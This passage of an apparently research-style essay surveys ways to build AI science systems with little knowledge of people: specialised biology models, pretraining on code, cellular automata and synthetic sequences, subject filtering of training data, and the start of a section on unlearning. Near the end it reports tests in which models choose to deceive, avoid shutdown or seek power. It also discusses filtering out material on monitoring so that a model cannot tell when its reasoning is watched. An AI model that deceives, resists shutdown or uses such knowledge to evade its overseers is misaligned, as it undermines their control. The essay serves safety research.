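None of these models can take a request such as "find a treatment for this disease". Evo 2 continues the DNA it receives, which *From prompts to genomes* contrasts with designing a sequence to meet a stated requirement. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes a partial solution that uses an earlier version of Evo. Bacterial genes with related functions are often neighbours, so a researcher can supply the DNA around a known gene and use the model to generate a new one with a similar function. But the researcher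 has to know which DNA to supply.

Another solution is to score the model's output. Brixi and colleagues wanted DNA that would be open to the cell's machinery in some places and closed in others. Evo 2 generated short pieces, two other specialised models predicted how open each would be, and a program kept those closest to the desired pattern. This is what Kumar and Garrabrant meant by translating a goal into a task with a clear measure of success. The researchers chose patterns that spelled words in Morse code, though no part of the system needed information about what Morse code is for. When collaborators put the DNA into mouse cells, the measured patterns closely matched the design.

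Many goals are harder to translate. Someone who wants a painkiller that isn't addictive has to decide which proteins to target, what side effects patients would accept, and which published findings to believe. A general language model can help with these decisions because it was trained on what people have written about pain, addiction and earlier drugs. Once the target is chosen, a specialised model can search for molecules without that knowledge.

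General models are starting to work alongside specialised ones. Arc Institute uses AI agents to find and clean up data from single-cell experiments, which is then used to train biological models. The agents need some understanding of human language because scientists describe their experiments in many different ways. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announces that the model's forecasts are available in Gemini, Search and Maps. A system that helps a user decide whether to hold a wedding outdoors has to understand the question, but it can get the forecast from a specialised model.

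Adding a general model gives up much of the safety benefit, because the combined system then contains a detailed model of humans. Some of the benefit may remain because, as with a proof checker, persuasion won't change the result when a laboratory tests whether a designed protein attaches to its target. The general model's reasons for choosing that target, or for dropping another, are much harder to check. A developer who wants to keep models of humans out entirely would have to leave these decisions to people, which would be considerably slower.

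A collection of specialised models would also fall short of Hubinger's STEM AI, which was meant to solve scientific problems in general. AlphaFold cannot forecast a storm, and Evo 2 cannot identify when a protein question is really a chemistry question. No one appears to have trained a single large model on measurements from many sciences, with almost no human text, and tested whether it could switch between those sciences.

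In July 2026, news emerged that Google had disbanded the AlphaFold team. *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) links the decision to the company's focus on Gemini. The decision doesn't mean that the specialised approach had failed. John Moult, who co-founded the blind test that AlphaFold won, told Randolph that DeepMind had done what it set out to do. Many of the staff had moved more than a year earlier, some to Isomorphic Labs, and other groups have continued the work.

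## Code and machine-generated sequences in place of prose

Evo 2 can work out a simple rule from examples, but it can't follow a written request or explain its answer. Language models can do both because they were trained on an enormous amount of prose, which also gives them most of their knowledge about people. A developer who wants to leave out that knowledge needs another way to teach general reasoning. Code is an obvious candidate, and several groups have recently tried sequences produced by simple algorithms. Text written by another language model would be less suitable, because it passes on what that model learned from people.

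### Code

A computer can check code by running it, much as a proof assistant checks a proof. But programmers also write code for other programmers to read. A function named "remind_if_unpaid" reveals that customers forget to pay, and comments and documentation may describe what a company sells and what its customers complain about. A programmer's style can also identify who wrote the code.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, measured how replacing prose with code affects a model. They trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from zero to 100%. The best share for English reasoning questions was 25%, which gave scores 3.4% higher than no code. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower on reasoning than the model trained only on text, and 86% lower on general knowledge. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*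 (2025), which pools results from existing models, finds a similar best share of code, 15–25%.

The loss in reasoning is hard to interpret. The fall from 40% to 32.7% is a relative drop of 18.3%, but guessing would score 25% on a four-option test, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. However, the questions were in English, which the code-only model could have learned only from names, comments and other text in the code, so some of the loss may come from weaker reading rather than weaker reasoning.

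Code was more useful as preparation for prose than as a replacement for it. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than one trained on 400 billion tokens of text.

Some of the benefit of training on code may come from the explanations that people write around it. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, assembled 10 trillion tokens of training data and separated executable programs, stripped of comments, from pages that mix code with explanation. They trained some models with the programs and others without, replacing the programs with more of the other material to keep the total the same. Including the programs greatly improved coding but lowered average scores on maths tests by about 14%, and the score on one set of olympiad problems by 47%.

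This result shows only that these models learned less maths from a token of bare code than from the token it replaced, not that code damages reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues replaced part of the maths data with documents that set out their reasoning in explicit steps, maths scores rose by about 18%. That fits Shah's view that models learn to reason partly from examples written by people. As with Mathlib, a developer could include such worked solutions without adding much knowledge of people. But the models also read web pages and books, so the experiment can't show how well a model would reason after reading only code and worked solutions.

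Adding code does not reliably reduce what a model knows about people either. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares nine mixtures of training data containing 25%, 35% or 45% code. Among models with about a billion parameters, more code correlated strongly with lower scores on tests of physical common sense (−0.94 and −0.77), but moderately with higher scores on a test of social reasoning (0.51). With only nine mixtures, the social result could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that code displaces knowledge of people when it makes up to 45% of the data.

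Models may also benefit more from the regular structure of code than from its logic. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers further trained existing models on code they had altered in various ways. Pseudocode and flowcharts could be as effective as real code, and even corrupted code with misleading content remained competitive if it kept its surface regularities. Because algorithms can produce regular structure, these results make it more plausible that sequences with no human author could help.

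### A model that sets its own coding tasks

Self-play can supply coding exercises as well as games. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model invents tasks and then solves them. It writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The software discards programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.

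A program, an input and the resulting output can be turned into a task for a model by hiding one of the three. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so an input of 5 gives 11. The model might have to predict the output from the program and the input, or find an input that makes the program return 11. In another kind of task, the model is given several inputs with their outputs and has to write a program that also works on cases it wasn't shown.

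The model earns 1 for a correct solution. Its reward for inventing a task depends on *s*, the share of attempts in which it solves that task:

*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and otherwise *r* = 1 − *s*

The model gets a reward of 0.75 for setting a task that it solves in two of eight attempts, and no reward for one that it always or never solves. It therefore learns to set tasks it can only just solve. The researchers started it with one example, a program that returns its input.

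This worked well on tests written by people. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen2.5 family rose from 23.9 to 39.1 in maths and from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, although the comparable models had trained on thousands of examples chosen by people. Training on human examples still gave better results in maths, where a model trained on 484,000 of them averaged 45.8.

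The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. The method requires a model already pretrained on a great deal of human text. The improvement also depended heavily on the starting model. It was 13.2 points for a Qwen coding model with 14 billion parameters, 5.7 points for one with 3 billion, and 3.2 points for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The self-play may mostly have drawn out abilities the models already had, as Rathi and Radford argue post-training generally does.

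The self-play did not remove what the models had learned about people, either. When the task was to write a program from examples, the model also wrote itself a hint in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama version occasionally produced reasoning they found concerning, and they call for research on safety during this kind of training.

### Predicting a grid of cells

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used cellular automata to train a language model before giving it any language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the cells around it. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, simple rules produce patterns that move and collide.

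Each grid has 12 rows and 12 columns, and every cell starts in one of ten states chosen at random. A tiny neural network with random weights reads a cell and its eight neighbours and determines the cell's next state. The network provides a fixed rule and is not trained, and every sequence uses a new rule. Many random rules produce dull patterns, so the researchers keep only sequences that a standard compression program cannot shrink to less than half their size.

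They then cut each grid into two-by-two blocks of cells. Each cell has ten possible states, so there are 10,000 possible blocks, each with its own token. A grid becomes 36 tokens with a marker at each end, and they join successive grids into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. The language model then trains on these sequences as it would on text.

Suppose a rule turns every cell with a 7 on its left into a 3. A model that infers this from the earlier grids can predict much of the next one. Memorising the rule wouldn't help with the next sequence, which follows a different rule, so the model has to learn to infer rules from what it has just seen.

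After 164 million tokens of this, Lee and colleagues discarded the parts of the model tied to the grid vocabulary, kept the rest, and pretrained it normally on text, maths or code. They measured the result mainly by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*th of *N* tokens, so perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty in ordinary pretraining. A model that always splits its probability equally among ten tokens, one of which is correct, has a perplexity of 10. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the grids lowered perplexity on web text by 5.7%, from 14.66 to 13.82. The average penalty fell by a smaller percentage, from about 2.69 to 2.63.

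Across the main experiments, perplexity fell by up to 6%, and the models reached the ordinary model's final performance up to 1.6 times faster. The effect on reasoning tests was less consistent. After further training on worked solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and the share solved in a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. The gain was larger on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts, but on a standard coding benchmark there was no statistically significant gain over ordinary pretraining.

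The grids apparently taught the model to look back through its context. Before any training on text, it had 22 times as many components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token as a model with random weights did. Such a component is useful in prose, where names and phrases recur, but it contains no information about the people who use them.

However, the grids came before human text and did not replace it. In the web-text experiment, the model then trained on 9 billion tokens written by people, about 55 times the number of grid tokens, so it had the same opportunity to learn about people as any other model. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pretrain entirely on generated data and then add a small, carefully chosen collection of text. They leave open whether automata could replace text on that scale.

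### Brackets, stacks and proofs

Researchers call this preliminary stage pre-pretraining. The idea predates today's chatbots, and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) traces it to models trained on music or artificial grammars before human language. Recent studies have tried many other kinds of abstract data.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained models on short sequences generated by simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or balancing brackets. To continue "( [ (" correctly, a model has to keep track of which brackets are still open and close them in reverse order. A small model trained first on brackets and then on retrieving an item from a long list succeeded at retrieval 98% of the time, compared with 10% without the bracket training. Shuffling the symbols in the sequences removed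 the benefit, so it depended on their order.

In larger models, adding only 0.1–0.3% of such data improved later learning. A model that started with this data needed only 55% as much web text, or 67% as much code, to reach the same loss. This reduces the human material and computing power needed for training, but it doesn't leave out any particular knowledge, because half of a huge web crawl still covers nearly every subject people write about.

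Formal logic can also replace some prose. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) generated proofs using 247 patterns of inference, including modus ponens. They trained a model to predict the next step of a proof, using about 2.5 billion tokens, and then trained it on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Training on proofs first lowered perplexity by less than 1%, but the model averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks, against 77.3% for an ordinary model, and reached 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of text.

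The choice of tasks probably favors the method. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with abstract practice had reached 80%, so they would have excluded any task that only the ordinary model could do. The abstract practice also used additional computing power.

Perplexity can miss effects of this kind. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small models to track a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. They then trained the models on ordinary text and on questions that require several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The stack training raised scores on one benchmark by up to 3.9 points out of 100, although it didn't make the models better at predicting text. Scores improved on questions where each step depends on the one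 before, but not on questions that compare separate facts.

Replacing the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, did not produce the same gains. Mixing the stack exercises into the text was far less effective than training on them before the text, and training on them afterwards had no benefit. A developer therefore can't assume that every abstract sequence will teach general reasoning.

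In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) found that training first on music, artificial grammars or cellular automata gave language models a better starting point than random weights. But additional language data was more efficient, and lower loss did not reliably bring better performance on linguistic tests.

### Comparisons at equal cost

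Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to these results in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They gave each method the same total amount of computation, so training on brackets or grids left less for text. Training partly on artificial data never led to better text prediction than training only on text. This was also true when they used code for the preliminary stage, and when they trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens.

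They also repeated the cellular automata experiment and at first found a similar benefit, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then gave the model smaller random starting values for its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The models with and without automata training both improved, but the one without improved enough to close the gap. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from correcting poor starting values, which a developer can do without automata.

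Lee and colleagues reported that 164 million grid tokens prepared a model better than 1.6 billion tokens of text. Part of the reason may be that such studies usually treat the first batch of text as a separate stage and then reset the training algorithm's record of recent updates. Stern and colleagues found that this reset alone made a text-only model worse.

The dispute isn't settled. Lee and colleagues saw gains in models with 3 billion parameters, larger than any Stern and colleagues describe, and their method also beat a version that copied only simple statistics of the trained weights. When Jiang and colleagues scrambled the weights of their pretrained models while preserving the range of values, most of the benefit disappeared. But they tested this on small algorithmic tasks, not text, so their result doesn't rule out Stern and colleagues' explanation.

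The findings on lasting effects are also more compatible than they first appear. Stern and colleagues found that models forget the artificial tasks once they are trained on text. Shinnick and colleagues found a benefit that lasted through billions of tokens of text, but only on a particular kind of question and after further training. Both could be true if a model loses its skill with stacks but keeps a mechanism that helps it link one fact to the next.

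Stern and colleagues tested a case especially relevant to a developer who wants to use little human text, limiting the text to 100 million tokens. Adding brackets and automata helped when they came with extra computing power, but with the same total computing power, rereading the text worked better. At about three quarters of a word per token, 100 million tokens is roughly 750 books of 100,000 words, few enough for people to choose every one. Rereading can't replace missing text indefinitely, however, and earlier research that Stern and colleagues cite found that its benefit drops quickly after about four passes. A model trained on so little text might also fail at theory of mind simply because it is weak, as the Pythia models did.

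### Training without natural data

At least one study has gone further than pre-pretraining, building on an argument in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) that random noise becomes more useful for training after passing through a random computation. Pure noise contains nothing for a model to learn, but a program that copies, repeats or rearranges it creates patterns.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two models from random weights. One, the generator, writes programs in a minimal programming language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. A computer runs each program on random input to produce a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The other model, the learner, trains on these sequences by predicting the next byte. Neither model trains on any data from the outside world.

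The generator needs a reason to write useful programs. Rewarding it for difficult sequences would fail, because it could make any sequence difficult by adding random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward sequences that fit with what the learner has recently been learning:

*r* = |Σᵢ *P*ᵢ *g*ᵢ *d*ᵢ|

For each weight *i*, *gᵢ* measures how a small change in that weight would affect the learner's error on the new sequence, *dᵢ* is how far the weight has moved since the halfway point of training so far, and *Pᵢ* is a scaling factor. If the learner has already learned a sequence, every *gᵢ* is close to zero. Random bytes would move the weights in directions unrelated to the learner's past progress, so the terms tend to cancel. The reward is high when a sequence is still difficult but extends something the learner has started to learn.

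The researchers then tested the learner on web text, images, speech, melodies and DNA without training it on any of them. Its loss fell predictably as they used more computing power *C*:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* *C*^(−*α*)

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, while *A* and *α* determine how quickly the rest disappears. If *α* were 0.1, ten times as much computing power would remove about 21% of the loss above *E*. Cowsik and colleagues report that their models improved at rates comparable to those of models trained directly on natural data. Improvement was much slower with programs drawn from a fixed random distribution, so it was important to let the generator adapt to the learner.

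A little information about the world still entered the training, because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by checking predictions on web text and DNA, and chose the reward after trying several alternatives. But so few choices can convey only a few bits about people, compared with the trillions of tokens in ordinary pretraining.

Predicting text in this way doesn't require understanding it. If the name "Margaret" has already appeared twice in a passage, "Marg" is probably followed by "aret", whatever the letters mean. Cowsik and colleagues expect their learner to pick up general patterns such as copying and nesting, but not the particular facts or symbols of any dataset, so it wouldn't know who Margaret was or that someone could lie to her.

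This method comes much closer than the others to producing a general learner without knowledge of humans, but the resulting system is much less useful. Cowsik and colleagues call it an initial proof of concept. The learner can pick up simple new tasks from examples in its prompt, but someone would have to teach it chemistry or engineering before it could design anything. Most existing material for teaching those subjects is prose.

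A developer could try to teach a model with proofs, measurements and bare code instead of prose. In a very small experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained a model on simple list operations and then on about 105 million tokens of Java code without documentation. The training on list operations made the model better at predicting code, so abstract data can help even when no prose follows. But the test measured only how well the model continued Java programs, which is a narrower skill than working out what a program should do.

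## Filtering a subject out of the training data

Data filtering means removing chosen material from the training data before the model learns from it. A developer who needs prose to teach a model chemistry or engineering could keep that prose but remove the parts about people. The forget domain is the subject the developer wants the model not to know, and the retain domain covers the subjects it should still know well.

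Developers already filter their training data, though usually for narrower reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from one language model's pretraining data. This removes some knowledge of individuals, but a model can learn how people in general think without such personal details. Developers' practices are hard to compare because their published descriptions often omit how much data they filtered, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out.

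### How a filter works

The developer first has to define the forget domain clearly enough that two people would agree about most examples. A person or, often, another AI model then labels a sample of text as inside or outside the domain. The developer uses these labels to train a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a text is to belong to the forget domain. The developer then chooses a threshold, runs the classifier over the whole dataset and removes everything that scores above it. Finally, the developer trains one model on what remains and a similar one on the full dataset, and compares them.

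Two measures describe how good a filter is:

recall = unwanted tokens removed / all unwanted tokens

precision = unwanted tokens removed / all tokens removed

Suppose a dataset contains a trillion tokens and 40% of them concern people. A filter with 95% recall removes 380 billion of those 400 billion tokens and leaves 20 billion. If it also wrongly removes 5% of the other 600 billion, the developer loses 30 billion useful tokens. The filter's precision is 380/410, or about 93%.

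Those figures would be hard for a real classifier to match, and one that did would still miss 20 billion tokens, equivalent to about 150,000 books. Reducing that to 100 million tokens, few enough for people to choose by hand, would require a recall of 99.975%. The missed text is also unlikely to be a random sample, because a classifier will recognise a psychology textbook more easily than a remark in a bug report about what users expect a button to do.

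Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. A paragraph that the classifier scores at 0.3 stays in the data at a threshold of 0.5 but is removed at 0.2, along with many harmless paragraphs with similar scores. Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R*. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and in the example it is 0.94. A developer who worries more about leaks than about lost text would set the threshold lower than this method does.

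### Removing documents or tokens

Rathi and Radford ran the most detailed public test of subject filtering. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in.

They compared a filter that removes whole documents with one that removes single tokens. A document filter is crude because most documents contain some medical text. By their classifier's count, about 77% of the documents in their educational web text had at least one medical token. Only about half the tokens in the documents that the document filter discarded were medical.

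Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They had Claude pick out the medical features, kept the 600 or so that passed a quality check, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker medical signal, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

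Labeling the entire dataset this way would have cost too much, so the researchers used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token to label it, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. Its F1 score on web text was 0.89.

Researchers tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text but skips them when calculating the model's penalty for wrong predictions, so the model reads them without being trained to predict them. Removal also skips them in the penalty, but replaces each one with a placeholder. Given "the nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", a model trained with loss masking can use all the preceding words to predict "lunch", while one trained with removal sees placeholders instead of the medical words. Loss masking preserves the context, but the model may learn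 something about medical words from their effect on the words that follow.

### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering mainly by compute slowdown:

slowdown = *C* / *C*ᵤ(*L*)

Here *C* is the compute used to train the filtered model, *L* is that model's loss on medical text, and *C*ᵤ(*L*) is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30× with document filtering and over 7,000× with token removal.

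These slowdowns look less dramatic as differences in model size. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an ordinary model about 5.5 times smaller, with some 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one about 84 times smaller, with some 22 million. The latter is smaller than any model in their stated range, so the exact figure probably involves some extrapolation.

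Loss on medical text also exaggerates the effect of token filtering, because the model was not trained to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore tested the largest models on the examination questions, where the filtered models scored around chance, and on common health questions, whose answers Claude judged. Token filtering made correct answers about ten times rarer according to the paper's text, and up to twenty times rarer according to a caption.

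One model trained with loss masking blamed botulism, a form of food poisoning, on "bullying, peer pressure, and social media". Psychology, psychiatry and mental illness were deliberately left out of the definition of medicine, so the filter did not target them. The model had apparently missed much of what it could have learned about disease and filled the gap with what it had learned about people.

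Filtering had no noticeable effect on scores in the humanities or in sciences unrelated to medicine, but token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

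The size of this advantage depends on the setup. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also filtered medicine out of educational web text, using a model with about a billion parameters. Its token filter and document filter each removed 20% of the tokens. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed about twice as much medical text as the document-filtered one, compared with almost nine times as much for Rathi and Radford's largest models. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, token filtering also did more than twice as much damage to the model's knowledge of biology as document filtering did, measured by its loss on the correct answers to biology questions.

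### Larger models and imperfect labels

Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a similarly favourable trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models with up to 3 billion parameters that were trained without viral proteins.

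Larger filtered models can still know more about the removed subject than smaller ones. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, the filtered models got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew, but they gained only about a third as much as the unfiltered models, so the gap widened. A large compute slowdown is therefore limited reassurance for a developer who cares about what a model can do, and not just how far it lags behind another.

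When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text could partly make up for a poor classifier, particularly in large models, but the model then learned everything else somewhat less well. They also found that starting to filter 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning.

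However, labels don't have to be very detailed. Rathi and Radford trained another token classifier by giving every token the label of its sentence or document, and the resulting filter was only slightly worse. This would help with a subject such as persuasion, where people may agree that a passage is manipulative without agreeing on which words make it manipulative.

### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

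One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to recognise it and respond appropriately. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests.

The model trained with token removal learned to refuse health questions better than the unfiltered model did. It refused about twice as many of the health questions it hadn't seen before, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

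Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model trained with token removal only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This is easier than identifying toxic passages, because their words also occur in harmless ones. The models were less able to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily give them different rules for different parts of medicine.

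The same training would be hard to apply to a science system meant to decline any task that involves reasoning about people. "Want", "think" and "know" are among the most common words in English, so a filter could hardly make them all unfamiliar to the model without ruining the text. If the filter left them in, the model would lack the cue of unfamiliar words that made refusal easy to learn.

### Deep ignorance

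In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out a subject closer to a real danger, areas of biology that could be misused. After removing documents about these areas, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of those in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage, which cut the share removed there from about 9% to 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

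O'Brien and colleagues found no decline in unrelated abilities, which they measured with tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They acknowledge that losing so much text could have effects that such tests miss. They replaced the removed documents by reusing some of the others or adding approved scientific text, so every model trained on the same number of tokens.

A developer who removed far more text could also reuse what remained. In the invented example, the filter leaves 590 billion tokens, so training on them about 1.7 times would bring the total back to a trillion, well within the roughly four passes that earlier research found useful. The developer's main problem would be losing the content of the removed text, rather than its volume.

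The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the removed subject when trained on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much training in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues restored their protein models' performance with a modest amount of computing, although larger models needed more.

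O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part for an attacker may be assembling good specialised data, which can take money and expert help. A developer who filtered out knowledge of human minds could not count on this obstacle, because text about people is easy to find.

Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the help of a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could still read and draw conclusions. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a finished model processes a subject, prevented the models from using the abstract in this way, but it failed when the researchers combined further training with information in the prompt.

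The weakness can be useful to a developer who keeps control of the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest supplying sensitive information from a separate database, and only to trusted users. A science system could likewise receive facts about patients' preferences when a drug trial required them, without having learned about people in general. This would work only if someone controlled everything else that went into the prompt, such as emails and search results.

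### Filtering discussion of AI

*Alignment Pretraining* is the closest existing test of what happens when a model knows little about its own situation. The researchers filtered discussion of AI out of the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Their filter removed any document containing one of 221 terms, including the names of AI companies, safety organisations and fictional villains such as HAL 9000. It also removed documents that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous" or "deceives".

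The researchers wanted high recall and accepted low precision. They designed the list to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labelled set that showed AI systems or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans, while removing less than a tenth of the training data. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Its rules would have removed, for example, a review that called a robot lawnmower dangerous. The list probably missed a larger share of such documents in the full dataset, because the researchers had designed it to catch those 230.

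They then gave the models 4,174 questions about situations in which an AI system could deceive people, avoid shutdown or seek power. Each question offered a good action and a bad one. On the main set of questions, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered data and 9% for a model whose unfiltered data also included invented documents about AI systems behaving well. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%.

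Filtering added little once the training data included good examples. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action in 9.3% of cases. Adding filtering reduced this to 7.3%. When the prompt contained only instructions for answering, adding filtering instead raised the rate from 13.2% to 15.6%. The researchers concluded that the benefit did not justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful text.

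This is a sensible conclusion about how to make a model choose the better of two answers. It is much less informative about hiding knowledge of overseers, because the questions measured what the model expected an AI assistant to do, not what it knew about monitoring. The filter may have helped by removing examples of AIs behaving badly. A model that behaves well because of good examples might still know exactly how its developers test it, which is a problem if the good behaviour turns out to be unreliable.

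*Alignment Pretraining* suggests that filtering may remain important for detailed descriptions of monitoring methods, which could help a model work out when someone is reading its reasoning. Rathi and Radford also propose removing material on tests and monitoring, and expect their results to carry over. That seems plausible because, like medical text, such material is a small part of the internet and has its own vocabulary. Of the kinds of knowledge that matter most for manipulation, knowledge of overseers and tests may be the easiest to filter out of pretraining data, though a model could still learn about graders during reinforcement learning.

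### From medicine to human minds

No one appears to have published a filter aimed at psychology, social reasoning or persuasion. Researchers also don't know which text such a filter should remove. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) suggests a future experiment to find out what kind of pretraining text strengthens theory of mind.

Medicine may be a poor guide to filtering out knowledge of minds because it is a fairly bounded subject. Many of its terms are rare elsewhere, and a model can describe a bridge or a battle without them. Most writing contains knowledge of minds, often in sentences that seem to be about other things. "She left the lights on so that burglars would think someone was home" contains a false belief, a plan to create it and a reason for doing so. Hiding the word "think" would remove very little of this. Hiding the whole sentence would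 be more effective, but doing so everywhere would remove most fiction and much of history, law and journalism.

Even with a perfect classifier, filtering out a subject would weaken a model's grasp of related subjects if the model uses the same abilities for both. Filtering out medicine might weaken its biology, and a science system might be able to lose a little of that. Filtering out theory of mind may weaken its language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports suggestive evidence that language models rely on partly the same mechanisms to reason about minds and to work out what a speaker means. A model that lost both abilities might fail to understand an indirect request from the engineer using it.

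O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies. They cite earlier studies in which removing toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Theory of mind doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a skill that a model can practise on almost any story. Removing the documents that discuss it explicitly would therefore leave most of the practice material in place.

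Computing costs alone would not rule out a direct experiment. *Alignment Pretraining* puts the cost of training one of its models from scratch at about $35,000. But those models were trained on only about 550 billion tokens, which may be too few to pass false-belief tests even without filtering, as with the Pythia models. A useful experiment would need an unfiltered model that passes such tests reliably, which probably means training on much more text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments with pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

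Someone would also have to decide what counts as knowledge of society. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that keyword filters can remove particular facts or events, while trained classifiers can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints. A classifier good enough to remove politics from a protein designer's training data could also remove one side of a political dispute from a public chatbot's. The risk is smaller for a specialised system that nobody consults about politics, but the developer would still have built a classifier that could be used on other systems.

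A narrower filter that removed only research on persuasion, advertising, negotiation and cognitive biases looks much more practical. This research has specialised vocabulary and makes up a limited share of the data, so the results on medicine are a better guide to filtering it than to filtering knowledge of human minds in general. Rathi and Radford's method could be used with few changes, and tests of persuasion could show whether the filtered model was worse than an unfiltered one at changing people's minds. The filter would serve much the same purpose as Skladany's proposed ban and have the same limits, since novels and newspapers would stay in the training data.

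## Removing knowledge after or during training

A developer who finds out after training that a filter missed part of a subject would have to filter the data again and train a new model. Unlearning avoids most of that work by changing the finished model instead. Ideally, the result would match what researchers call an oracle model, one that was never trained on the subject.

Removing knowledge of one subject from a model is hard because each weight usually affects predictions about many subjects, and a single fact may depend on many weights. Most unlearning methods therefore train the model further, with a new loss that is lower when the model does badly on the domain to be forgotten and well on everything else.

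### Representation misdirection

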